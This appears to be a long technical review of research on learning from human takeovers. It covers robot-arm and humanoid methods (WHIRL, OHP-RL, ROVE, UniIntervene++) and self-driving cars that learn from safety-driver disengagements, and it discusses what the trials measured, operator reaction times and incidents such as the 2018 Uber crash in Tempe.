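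HIL-SERL's results vary widely between laboratories. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026), it plugged in a USB connector every time after about five hours of training. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026), it was given two hours of human data for a similar task with three kinds of plug and succeeded in 3.3% of attempts. A new method's lead over HIL-SERL therefore depends heavily on the task and on how long the researchers train HIL-SERL.

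### Predicting what the operator would stop

RLIF and HIL-SERL change the policy after a takeover. WHIRL, which Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, also learns to predict takeovers. The robot in its trials is an arm with a four-fingered hand. The operator presses a foot pedal to take control, then steers the arm with a 3D mouse and the fingers with a glove.

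The pedal also produces the labels. From each recorded step, a small learned simulator learns to predict the next state, the reward, whether the attempt will end, and whether the operator will be in control at the next step. In addition to the usual training for reward, the policy learns to prefer actions with a high value of

predicted reward − P(attempt ends) − 0.4 × P(takeover) − uncertainty

where the uncertainty is the disagreement among five networks about the next state. If two grasps are otherwise equal but the chance of a takeover is 50% for one and 5% for the other, the first scores 0.18 lower. The simulator looks only one step ahead, because longer predictions accumulated too much error for a hand with 16 joints.

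Yin and colleagues keep the takeover prediction out of the policy's value function. Otherwise, one operator's habits would lower the estimated value of every state leading up to a takeover, as happens by design in RLIF. The prediction still reflects how cautious that operator was, and they expect it would need recalibrating for a much bolder or more careful one.

The WHIRL trials covered five tasks: picking up a cube, picking up a LEGO piece, picking and placing an object, pulling open a drawer, and a longer task of opening a drawer, placing an object inside and closing it. With the pedal disabled, so that the operator could only stop the robot in an emergency, WHIRL succeeded in 122 of 130 attempts. The same system without the simulator, which still learned from takeovers, succeeded in 93. The difference was statistically clear for the three picking tasks and weaker for the two drawer tasks.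 One operator supervised all the training and knew which method was running.

WHIRL also needed less human intervention. At the end of training on the drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of the steps, compared with 11.3% without the simulator. Yin and colleagues describe this as an 84% reduction, but each figure covers only the last five attempts. An attempt lasts at most 22.5 seconds, so over those five attempts the operator was in control for at most about 2 seconds with WHIRL and 13 seconds without the simulator.

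### Rough and clumsy corrections

An operator trying to prevent an accident may just pull the robot away, which doesn't demonstrate how to do the task. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot proposed. Training moves the policy towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one. The strength of this push follows the same curve as the Bradley-Terry formula, so it weakens as the policy's current action gets closer to the person's. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes that strength towards zero.

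Mo and colleagues tested OHP-RL on a robot arm that had to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. Without human help, its final policies succeeded 100%, 70% and 68% of the time, compared with 98%, 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL. The paper does not give the number of test runs. In another test with the sandbag, the operator always moved the arm away from danger instead of towards the goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of SILRI, a rival method that partly imitates the corrections, fell from 66% to 30%. Protective corrections are therefore usable but clearly less informative than corrections towards the goal.

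The preferences alone were also not enough. When Mo and colleagues removed the part of training that used the task reward, success at pressing the bell fell to 34%. RLIF had worked without a task reward, but on different tasks, and its only information about progress came from the operator's takeovers.

Corrections are harder still on a humanoid robot. In the trials described in *ROVE* (2026), a supervisor pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. An operator wearing a virtual reality headset and motion-capture equipment then copies the robot's pose as closely as possible before the supervisor hands over control. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull back the robot's hand at first, so *ROVE* divides each corrected attempt into the robot's own behaviour, the operator's adaptation, and the recovery.

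The researchers put a large penalty at the end of the period in which the operator adapts to taking over, so that the robot does not learn the operator's fumbling as part of a good recovery. When they moved the penalty to the start of the takeover and left the other settings unchanged, success at wiping a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%. The system also trains a value function that gives more weight to outcomes that are better than expected than to those that are worse. It uses this function to mark which recorded actions the robot should imitate, whether a person or the robot performed them.

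Over three rounds of data collection and training, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task (20 test runs) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster (30 test runs). HG-DAgger, which copied every correction, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often moved hesitantly. This agrees with what Teegavarapu and colleagues found in simulation about the quality of corrections.

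### Letting a program do most of the intervening

Lin and colleagues' UniIntervene++ gives most of the operator's job to a program, which can control the arm in three ways. It can let the learning policy act, steer the arm towards a point on a successful demonstration, or run a hand-built routine that locates the objects and carries out planned movements. The program learns from experience which choice leads to the most reward, with a small penalty for using either form of assistance. From time to time, it must leave the policy unassisted for a while to see how much the policy has improved. A person can still override everything.

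UniIntervene++'s final policies succeeded in an average of 89.7% of attempts across five tasks, including inserting a tube and folding a towel, with 60 attempts per task. HIL-SERL averaged 83.7%. The operator controlled 0.77% of the training steps with UniIntervene++, versus 54% with HIL-SERL. But a person or a program overrode the policy in 56% of UniIntervene++'s steps, so the method mainly replaced the person's help with automatic help. Most of that automatic help depended on task-specific engineering. When Lin and colleagues removed the hand-built routine from two tasks, success fell to zero on both.

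As the policy for moving a ring improved, the program gave it more control, raising its share from 36% to 91%. However, the program learns when to help from task rewards and costs, which don't measure harm. It could therefore leave the policy in control when the policy takes a dangerous shortcut that usually completes the task.

### Less practice and less exploration

A robot that learns faster spends less time acting on a poor policy. In each state, Wang and Wang compare the estimated values of the policy's action and a recorded action, and train the policy to imitate the better one. After half an hour of training, about a tenth of the time HIL-SERL took, their robot plugged in a USB connector in 99% of attempts. If accidents were equally frequent per hour, the shorter training would mean about a tenth as many accidents, but Wang and Wang measured only success and time.

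Guo and colleagues avoid random exploration by training only on what operators do during takeovers. They leave a large pretrained robot model unchanged and train a small module to add a correction to each of its actions. With two hours of human work, success at inserting plugs rose from 10% to 53.3%, measured over 30 attempts. HG-DAgger reached 20% with the same amount of work. The robot can still do damage when the pretrained model fails.

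Operators tend to slow down near a socket, and Guo and colleagues regard this as a side effect of remote control. Their training labels therefore keep the operator's path but restore the model's usual step length. This could increase the risk, because an operator working beside a fragile part may have slowed down on purpose.

### What the trials measured

The share of human control has a different meaning in each of the four main trials of 2026.

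| Trial | Test runs | Success without help | Human control during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHIRL (Yin and colleagues) | 20 or 30 for each of 5 tasks | 85% to 100% | 1.8% in the last five attempts at the drawer |
| OHP-RL (Mo and colleagues) | Not given | 68% to 100% | Falls over time, shown only as curves |
| *ROVE* | 20 and 30 | 80% and 86.7% | 25.5% and 4.5% of the time in corrected attempts |
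| UniIntervene++ (Lin and colleagues) | 60 for each of 5 tasks | 85% to 96.7% | 0.77% of all steps |

None of the four papers reports damage, near misses or the force with which the robot struck anything, so readers cannot tell from the results whether one method was safer than another. The omission does not imply that anything broke. The robots in OHP-RL and UniIntervene++ sensed force, so the researchers could have reported the highest force in each attempt. Yin and colleagues counted drops and movements outside the permitted area as failures in their final tests, but combined them with attempts that ran out of time.

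WHIRL's figures come closest to measuring risk because the operator followed a fixed rule and pressed the pedal only when the robot was about to leave the permitted area, or when it had dropped the object or visibly lost its grip and could still pick the object up. Fewer takeovers under this rule should mean fewer such events, provided the operator applied it equally strictly to both methods. But the reported figure is the share of steps under human control, so one long recovery counts as much as many brief ones.

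Elsewhere, a low share of human control can simply mean that the operator waited. The humanoid at the toaster often made three to five failed attempts to insert the bread before anyone took over. Human control accounted for only 4.5% of the total because these attempts took so long. The recordings also omit the pause before each takeover, although the operator was busy getting into position then.

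The share of human control is also a poor measure of workload. Liu and colleagues call it simplistic and point out that the Sirius operator had to watch the robot constantly. With UniIntervene++, the operator controlled the robot for about 24 seconds of the 131 minutes of training on the ring task. Those seconds may have been the most important, since Lin and colleagues say that people stepped in mainly early on, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. None of these trials measured whether the operators stayed alert, which is hard to do for two hours when so little intervention is needed.

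*ARMADA* (2025) uses the falling share of human intervention to justify giving one operator more robots. Its system detects failures automatically, and the share fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, though ARMADA's share started higher. An operator with several robots can help only one at a time, so safety depends on the system detecting danger early enough and on no other robot needing help at that moment.

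### Dangers that are too fast to catch

Among these trials, only Sirius has a measured reaction time. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took about 2 seconds on average to correct the robot after it began to go wrong, long enough for 15 robot actions. They used this figure to decide how many steps to discard before each takeover. The 2-second average comes from one person doing delicate assembly work and includes the time needed to notice the error. An operator waiting for a single obvious danger might react faster.

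Two seconds is enough time for the operator to respond to many of the mistakes in these trials. A gear that sits beside its shaft stays there until someone moves it, and the operator can unfold a badly folded towel. If an arm drifts slowly towards the edge of its workspace, the operator can see the problem developing and move the arm back.

A falling object gives the operator much less time. From a height of 20 centimetres it reaches the table in 0.2 seconds, so the operator has to notice the grip weakening before the object falls. WHIRL's rule allowed the operator to take over after a drop, which is reasonable for a LEGO piece but useless for the porcelain cup that worried Rahtz and colleagues. A learned prediction of takeovers could give an earlier warning. But if the operator usually presses the pedal after the drop, the simulator learns to predict the drop only one step before the pedal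 press.

Force can also build up without visible movement, for example when an arm presses a misaligned plug against a socket. The humanoid's operators had limited force and touch feedback through their equipment. Robots need built-in protection against this, through limits on speed and force or through compliant control, which lets an arm give way when it meets resistance. The arms in WHIRL and OHP-RL used compliant control, so their safety during training did not depend only on the operator.

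The takeover itself can cause a sudden movement if the operator's hand is in a different position from the robot's. WHIRL prevents this by starting from the robot's current finger positions and adding only the operator's later movements. The humanoid's controller smooths the switch between sources of commands. Both of the humanoid's tasks also allow it to stand still while its operator gets into position. *ROVE* says that extending the method to walking will require work on the safety of interventions.

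Mobile robots cannot always wait for an operator to react. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted Proxy Value Propagation to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot, and trained each in under 15 minutes with a person at a joystick. The delivery robot learned to drive down a corridor 2.5 metres wide where people sometimes crossed its path. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 2 metres before an operator with a 2-second reaction time could begin to brake it, too late to protect someone who stepped out 1 metre ahead.

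After training, the delivery robot stopped correctly in all 20 tests in which a person suddenly appeared in front of it. It succeeded in 18 of 20 tests with a person walking around it and 17 of 20 with fixed obstacles. A policy trained to imitate the same amount of demonstration data succeeded in 12, 9 and 10 of these tests, respectively. These are the most direct safety results from any of the physical trials, because a collision counted as a failure. However, getting stuck also counted as a failure, and Peng and colleagues do not report the two separately or report collisions during training. Even for the test with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.

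## Takeovers by drivers on real roads

Test cars have safety drivers, and many ordinary drivers now supervise software that steers and brakes for them. Their takeovers can serve as labels, just as an operator's corrections to a robot arm can. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a Renault Twizy, a small two-seat electric car, on a 250-metre stretch of private road.

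Their program received images from one camera, along with the car's speed and steering angle. It set a steering angle and a target speed, starting from random settings. When the car left its lane and could no longer recover, the safety driver took control, which ended the run, and drove the car back to the middle of the lane for the next one. The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed, so the total was roughly the distance the car covered before it needed help. Staying still would avoid RLIF's penalty for needing help, but it earns nothing under this reward.

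| Policy | Training runs | Training distance | Training time | Distance per takeover in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | None | None | 7.35 m |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | None | None | 22.7 m |
| Trained on raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 minutes | 143.2 m |
| Trained on compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 minutes | No takeover in 250 m |

These are the best results for each method, and one run of 250 metres without a takeover is a very short test. It shows with 95% confidence only that the car averages at least about 83 metres between takeovers. Kendall and colleagues had also tuned the learning program in a simulator beforehand, so the car's 15 minutes don't include all the work that went into training.

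The training was safe mainly because the car was slow and the road was private. A run ended automatically if the speed exceeded 10 km/h, at which a car moves less than 3 metres in a second. Runs in the fastest experiment averaged 18 metres, and failures that frequent would be intolerable in traffic. More random variation in the car's actions produced more useful data but made the car harder for the safety driver to anticipate, so the researchers had to limit it.

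The set-up accounted for takeovers that had nothing to do with bad driving. For example, if the driver had to stop because somebody else wanted to use the road, an "undo" command deleted the run and restored the previous version of the model. Few later data sets label such takeovers, and researchers now put a lot of work into reconstructing the labels.

Kendall and colleagues expected the method to weaken as the car improved, since rarer interventions would give it less to learn from. They also noted that a car rewarded for distance might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across traffic. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported a more confident early forecast from the team, that a car driving 95% as well as a person could learn from its safety driver's reactions and might be "super-human" after a few months. In December 2019, Wayve (2019), the company behind the experiment,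 described research that focused on copying human driving.

### Why a takeover is an ambiguous label

The simplest way to use a recorded takeover is to train the policy to imitate the driver's action. *DTCCL* (2025), which concerns self-driving buses, defines a disengagement as a moment when a human driver overrides the system. If the driver's action differs from the policy's, the state at that moment and the driver's action become a training sample. This treats the driver as correcting a mistake, but drivers often take over for other reasons.

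Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The cars' assistance systems control steering and speed while the driver watches the road. In about 60% of the takeovers, the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping for something like a red light. Many of these systems are not designed for such manoeuvres, so these takeovers are not evidence that the system was driving badly in its lane.

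It can be hard to tell why a driver took over, even from video. When Wang and Zhou's team labelled 325 clips a second time without seeing the first labels, the two sets of labels agreed on the type of situation in 79.4% of clips. The car's recorded signals may also lack the cause, and a program that learned only from them could not link the driver's braking to it. In about 30% of the takeovers in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead, the video showed a vehicle that was missing from the signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them.

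Takeovers carry some information about danger. Wang and Zhou fitted a formula to the way people braked after taking over, then used it to estimate how a person would have driven in the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the assisted car closed in on the vehicle ahead faster than the formula predicted. But this comparison improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, raising the standard score from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

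No recording can show what would have happened without the takeover. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another and closing the gap at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is 4 seconds. If the driver brakes now, the recording looks the same whether the system would have braked half a second later or not at all. In the first case the policy needs at most a slight adjustment, but in the second it has a potentially fatal fault. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish the two.

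### Moving the driver's correction earlier

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, tried to repair these labels afterwards. They used a driving model already installed in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, where drivers or professional testers supervised it. Each takeover triggered a recording of the 30 seconds before it and the 30 seconds after. Removing faulty recordings left 11,162 takeovers, or about 186 hours of driving if every recording was complete. Navigation errors accounted for 35.8% of the original takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and avoiding obstacles for 22.3%.

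A model that copies these recordings can learn to react as late as the driver did, a problem Luo and colleagues warned of when they introduced RLIF. If the model's plan was reasonable but the driver took over anyway, the model also learns to avoid that plan. The method therefore looks for a better way to drive in the 6 seconds before each takeover.

1. Shift the driver's correction earlier, by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, a shift of 2.5 seconds moves the start of the manoeuvre back by about 35 metres.
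2. Add the 32 paths that the driving model itself proposed, with three randomly altered copies of each. These provide alternatives when the takeover was needless or the shifted path would leave the road.
3. Train a second program to score all these paths. It learns from normal driving, and from the driving after takeovers, that paths close to the recorded one are good. It also learns to score a recorded path that led to a takeover below the alternatives.
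4. Where an alternative scores clearly higher than the recording, use it as the new training target. Otherwise, keep the recording.
5. Retrain the part of the driving model that plans the car's path.

The third step again uses the form of the Bradley-Terry formula. If s is the score of the path that led to the takeover and m is a kind of average score for the alternatives, the penalty in training is

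log(1 + exp(s − m))

The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the recorded path scores 2 lower. This is equivalent to labeling a typical alternative as better than what the car did. Nobody compared the two, and no car drove the alternatives, so the label is an assumption about what the takeover meant. It would be wrong if the takeover was needless. The restriction in the fourth step limits the damage from wrong labels, and the method replaced about a third of the targets in the 6 seconds before takeovers.

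Ren and colleagues tested the resulting model in 587 difficult scenes, rebuilt in a simulator from takeovers held back from training. The installed model succeeded in 70.9% of them, a model trained to copy the recordings in 75.3%, and the new model in 81.6%. The new method improved the model in all five kinds of scene, while plain copying made it slightly worse in two, including scenes where another vehicle cuts in.

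When corrections were shifted by no more than 1.5 seconds, the success rate was about 76%, and most of the advantage over plain copying disappeared. This suggests that many drivers' corrections came at least two seconds later than ideal, although a larger set of alternatives may also have helped in itself.

All of this improvement was measured in simulation. The other vehicles in the rebuilt scenes repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so they did not brake for it even when a real driver would have. The paper lists checks for invalid output and for collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs. It does not mention checking whether the car followed its route, although navigation was the most common reason for takeovers.

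### Finding the reason and rebuilding the scene

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, try to infer the reason for each takeover before using it. Their method searches backward from the takeover for something absent from the driving policy's training. A prediction model, trained on the policy's past experience, generates 1,000 possible next positions for each nearby road user. If the actual position is extremely improbable given these predictions, the method treats that moment as the start of the problem. If it finds no such moment, it classifies the takeover as casual and discards it.

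For the remaining cases, the program rebuilds the scene in a simulator and trains the policy there. In some runs the cyclist or car behaves as surprisingly as it did on the road. In others it moves normally and reacts to the policy's car, so that the policy does not memorise one recording or learn to stop for everyone.

Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 takeovers from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. They used the CARLA driving simulator to rebuild 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of a car suddenly cutting in. They trained on fewer than five cases of each kind and tested on all 200.

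A policy trained on exact replays of the recordings passed 55% of the crossing cases and collided in the other 45%. The new method raised the pass rate to 82% and cut the collision rate to 0%, with the car getting stuck in the remaining cases. In the cut-in cases, the pass rate rose from 58% to 81% and the collision rate fell from 42% to 6%. When the researchers started the rebuilt scene at the moment of the takeover, training barely improved the policy because the mistake had already happened. Starting at a random moment made the policy too cautious, and it got stuck in 39% of the crossing cases.

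The evidence that the method recognises needless takeovers is weaker. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 2,400 moments of normal driving, treating each as if a driver had casually intervened, rather than on takeovers that drivers had explained. The method classified 92.5% of these moments correctly. It would also miss some real faults, because it checks only for surprising behaviour by others. If a car brakes too late behind an ordinary queue, nobody else has done anything unusual, so the method would discard the driver's takeover.

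The researchers ran these tests on a policy they had trained in CARLA, not on the robotaxis' own software. The experiment therefore shows that scenes from road takeovers can improve a policy in simulation, but not that the robotaxis would have needed fewer takeovers.

*World Engine* (2026) finds difficult scenes without needing a takeover. A driving model plans a path through each recorded scene, and a simple simulator checks whether the car would hit something or leave the road. The system then builds 3D reconstructions of the scenes where the model failed, with realistic camera images. A learned model of traffic varies how the other road users behave, and the driving model practises in these scenes by reinforcement learning.

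On a public benchmark of rare scenes, further training on the fixed recordings left the success rate almost unchanged at about 73%, while practice in the varied, interactive scenes raised it to 88.9%. The researchers then applied the method to Huawei's driver assistance system, starting from a model trained on more than 80,000 hours of road driving. In simulated tests with vehicles cutting in, collisions fell by 45.5%. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in other rare scenes fell by 15.8%.

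This is the only one of these recent studies with a road test. Over about 200 km in Shanghai, the improved model needed no interventions and the original needed one, when it tried to accelerate as another car began to merge in front of it. A difference of one intervention is far too small to establish an improvement, since either of two equally good models could just as easily have needed it. The simulated results are much stronger evidence because they rest on thousands of cases, but they only show how the models perform in the simulator.

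### When the driver who takes over is a program

Car companies usually own the recordings of road takeovers, so *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used takeovers by a program in the CARLA driving simulator. The program has access to the exact position of everything in the simulation. It monitors the driving policy and takes control for 2 seconds if it predicts a collision or if the policy's steering differs too much from its own.

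The policy learns from these takeovers in two stages. It first copies the program's actions, as in DAgger, and then learns to prefer each of those actions to the one it would have chosen. The driving score combines progress along the route with obedience to traffic rules. After one round, copying alone raised the score from 61.8 to 63.6, preferences alone raised it to 63.4, and both stages together raised it to 65.9. Four rounds raised it to 71.4, and a fifth did not help. The share of routes completed on time without a violation rose from 25% to 41%.

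*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same supervising program with a driving model that also writes a short description of what it is about to do and why. After a takeover, the researchers knew its cause but not exactly how the car should have steered just before it. For the second before the takeover, they therefore trained the model to write a warning, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision, and gave it no target for steering or speed.

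In the first round of training, these early warnings raised the average time to collision from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds. The driving score rose by only half a point, so the main benefit was a larger safety margin. The model also practised in simplified reconstructions of the takeovers. After three rounds, its driving score had risen from 84.8 to 89.7. The score was highest when takeovers made up 20% of the training examples and lowest when the researchers trained the model on takeovers alone.

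| Study | Training data | Measured gain | Where it was shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 11,162 road takeovers | Success up from 70.9% to 81.6% | Simulator rebuilt from road recordings |
| Zhou and colleagues | A few cases from 2,843 road takeovers | Cases passed up from 55% to 82% and from 58% to 81%, compared with training on replays | CARLA |
| Liu and colleagues | About 27,000 samples from a program's takeovers | Driving score up from 61.8 to 71.4 | CARLA |
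| Gao and colleagues | About 150,000 samples from and just before a program's takeovers | Driving score up from 84.8 to 89.7 | CARLA |
| *World Engine* | Over 80,000 hours of road driving, plus rebuilt scenes | Cut-in collisions down 45.5%; interventions down from 1 to 0 in 200 km | Simulator; road |

The two studies with a supervising program avoid the hardest part of the problem, because the program monitors constantly, can react at once, and always takes over for one of a few fixed reasons. Gao and colleagues can write an accurate warning for the second before a takeover only because they know which rule triggered the takeover. With a human driver, they would first have to infer the reason, as Zhou and colleagues do.

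### Whether drivers step in early enough

A takeover can prevent harm only if it comes in time. Most research on takeover times uses driving simulators in which drivers are alerted to take control. Wang and Zhou cite a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so when there was no emergency. At 50 km/h, a car covers 26 metres in the shorter time and more than 350 in the longer one. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are busy with something else.

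These figures do not apply directly to someone who supervises a learning policy. Such experiments usually start timing at the alert, but a policy that is about to make a mistake often gives no alert, so the supervisor has to be attentive enough to notice the problem first. Morando and colleagues (2021) recorded where drivers looked before and after they switched off Tesla's Autopilot on ordinary journeys, and found that they spent less time looking at the road before than after.

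The danger can continue after a driver takes control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. In a separate review of 323 cases of rapid closing, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds in 40%. Drivers braked harder when the gap was closing faster, and about three-quarters of the 2,031 conflicts ended within five seconds.

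A safety driver who is not watching the road cannot do any of this. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact.

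The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

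Nobody intervened for almost all of those 5.6 seconds, so a method that counts a lack of intervention as approval would have recorded several seconds of approval while the car drove towards a pedestrian.

### What trained safety drivers prevent

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) provides the best evidence in favour of safety drivers. It covers 6.1 million miles (9.8 million km) of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained driver at the wheel. After each relevant takeover, Schwall and colleagues at Waymo simulated how the car would have continued by itself and how other road users would have responded.

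The cars were involved in 18 collisions or minor contacts, and simulations predicted another 29 if the safety drivers had not taken over. On this estimate, the drivers prevented about 60% of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred. The study also shows a way to estimate what would have happened without a takeover, although the estimate's accuracy depends on how realistically the company's own simulator models other road users.

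Prevented contacts were rare, at about one per 340,000 km, but takeovers are much more common. California has required companies to report disengagements during tests on its public roads, and Zhou and colleagues cite a US average of one disengagement per 47,000 km, from a 2021 analysis of such reports. If both figures applied to the same cars, about one reported disengagement in seven would have prevented a contact. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different fleets and places, but it agrees with the other evidence that most takeovers do not avert a crash.

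The official reports are a poor measure of safety. California's definition covers failures of the technology and situations where the driver must take control immediately for safety. Each company decides which of its takeovers qualify, and a company that tests on empty suburban roads will report fewer than one that tests in a city centre. The reports also leave out driver assistance systems like those in Wang and Zhou's study.

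They do give a sense of how scarce these labels become. At one takeover per 47,000 km, collecting as many as Ren and colleagues did (11,162) would take about 525 million km of driving. Ren's team collected that many because their cars needed help far more often and the drivers also stepped in over matters such as a missed turn. The safer the policy is, the more supervision each useful label requires, as with the Atari agents that Saunders and colleagues supervised.

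### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Once a company removes the safety driver, it loses this source of labels, and remote staff replace only part of it. Waymo explained in 2024 that its cars can request help from remote staff in an unclear situation, such as a blocked road. The staff answer a question or suggest a route, but the car's software stays in control and can reject the suggestion.

Such an answer is a label from a person, but the car's software triggers the request. This arrangement is robot-gated, so it provides no labels on dangers the software does not recognise. Uber's software in Tempe would have had to detect that it could not interpret its sensor data and then receive an answer, all in less than six seconds.

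In December 2025, Waymo described another source of feedback, a program called the Critic that searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving. The company then generates better alternatives for those moments, trains the driving software on them, and checks the result in simulation. This resembles the method of Ren and colleagues, except that a program rather than a driver decides that something went wrong. The program can examine every kilometre without fatigue affecting the results, but it needs its own standard of good driving and will miss any kind of mistake that the standard omits.

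Recordings also contain only what has happened to the fleet. *World Engine* cannot find a type of danger that is missing from its logs, and its reconstructed images get worse when the simulated car moves far from the recorded path. Learned simulators that generate new scenes could fill this gap. In February 2026, Waymo presented one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds, to simulate events that its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado. These scenes are the hardest to check against reality because there are few or no recordings to compare them with.

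Training in a simulator still requires someone to define good driving. *World Engine* uses a hand-written reward for avoiding collisions, staying in lane and making progress, and acknowledges that this may miss some of what people want from a driver. A passenger who finds a legal manoeuvre frightening cannot take over the steering, so the training data will not include that judgement unless the company asks for it.
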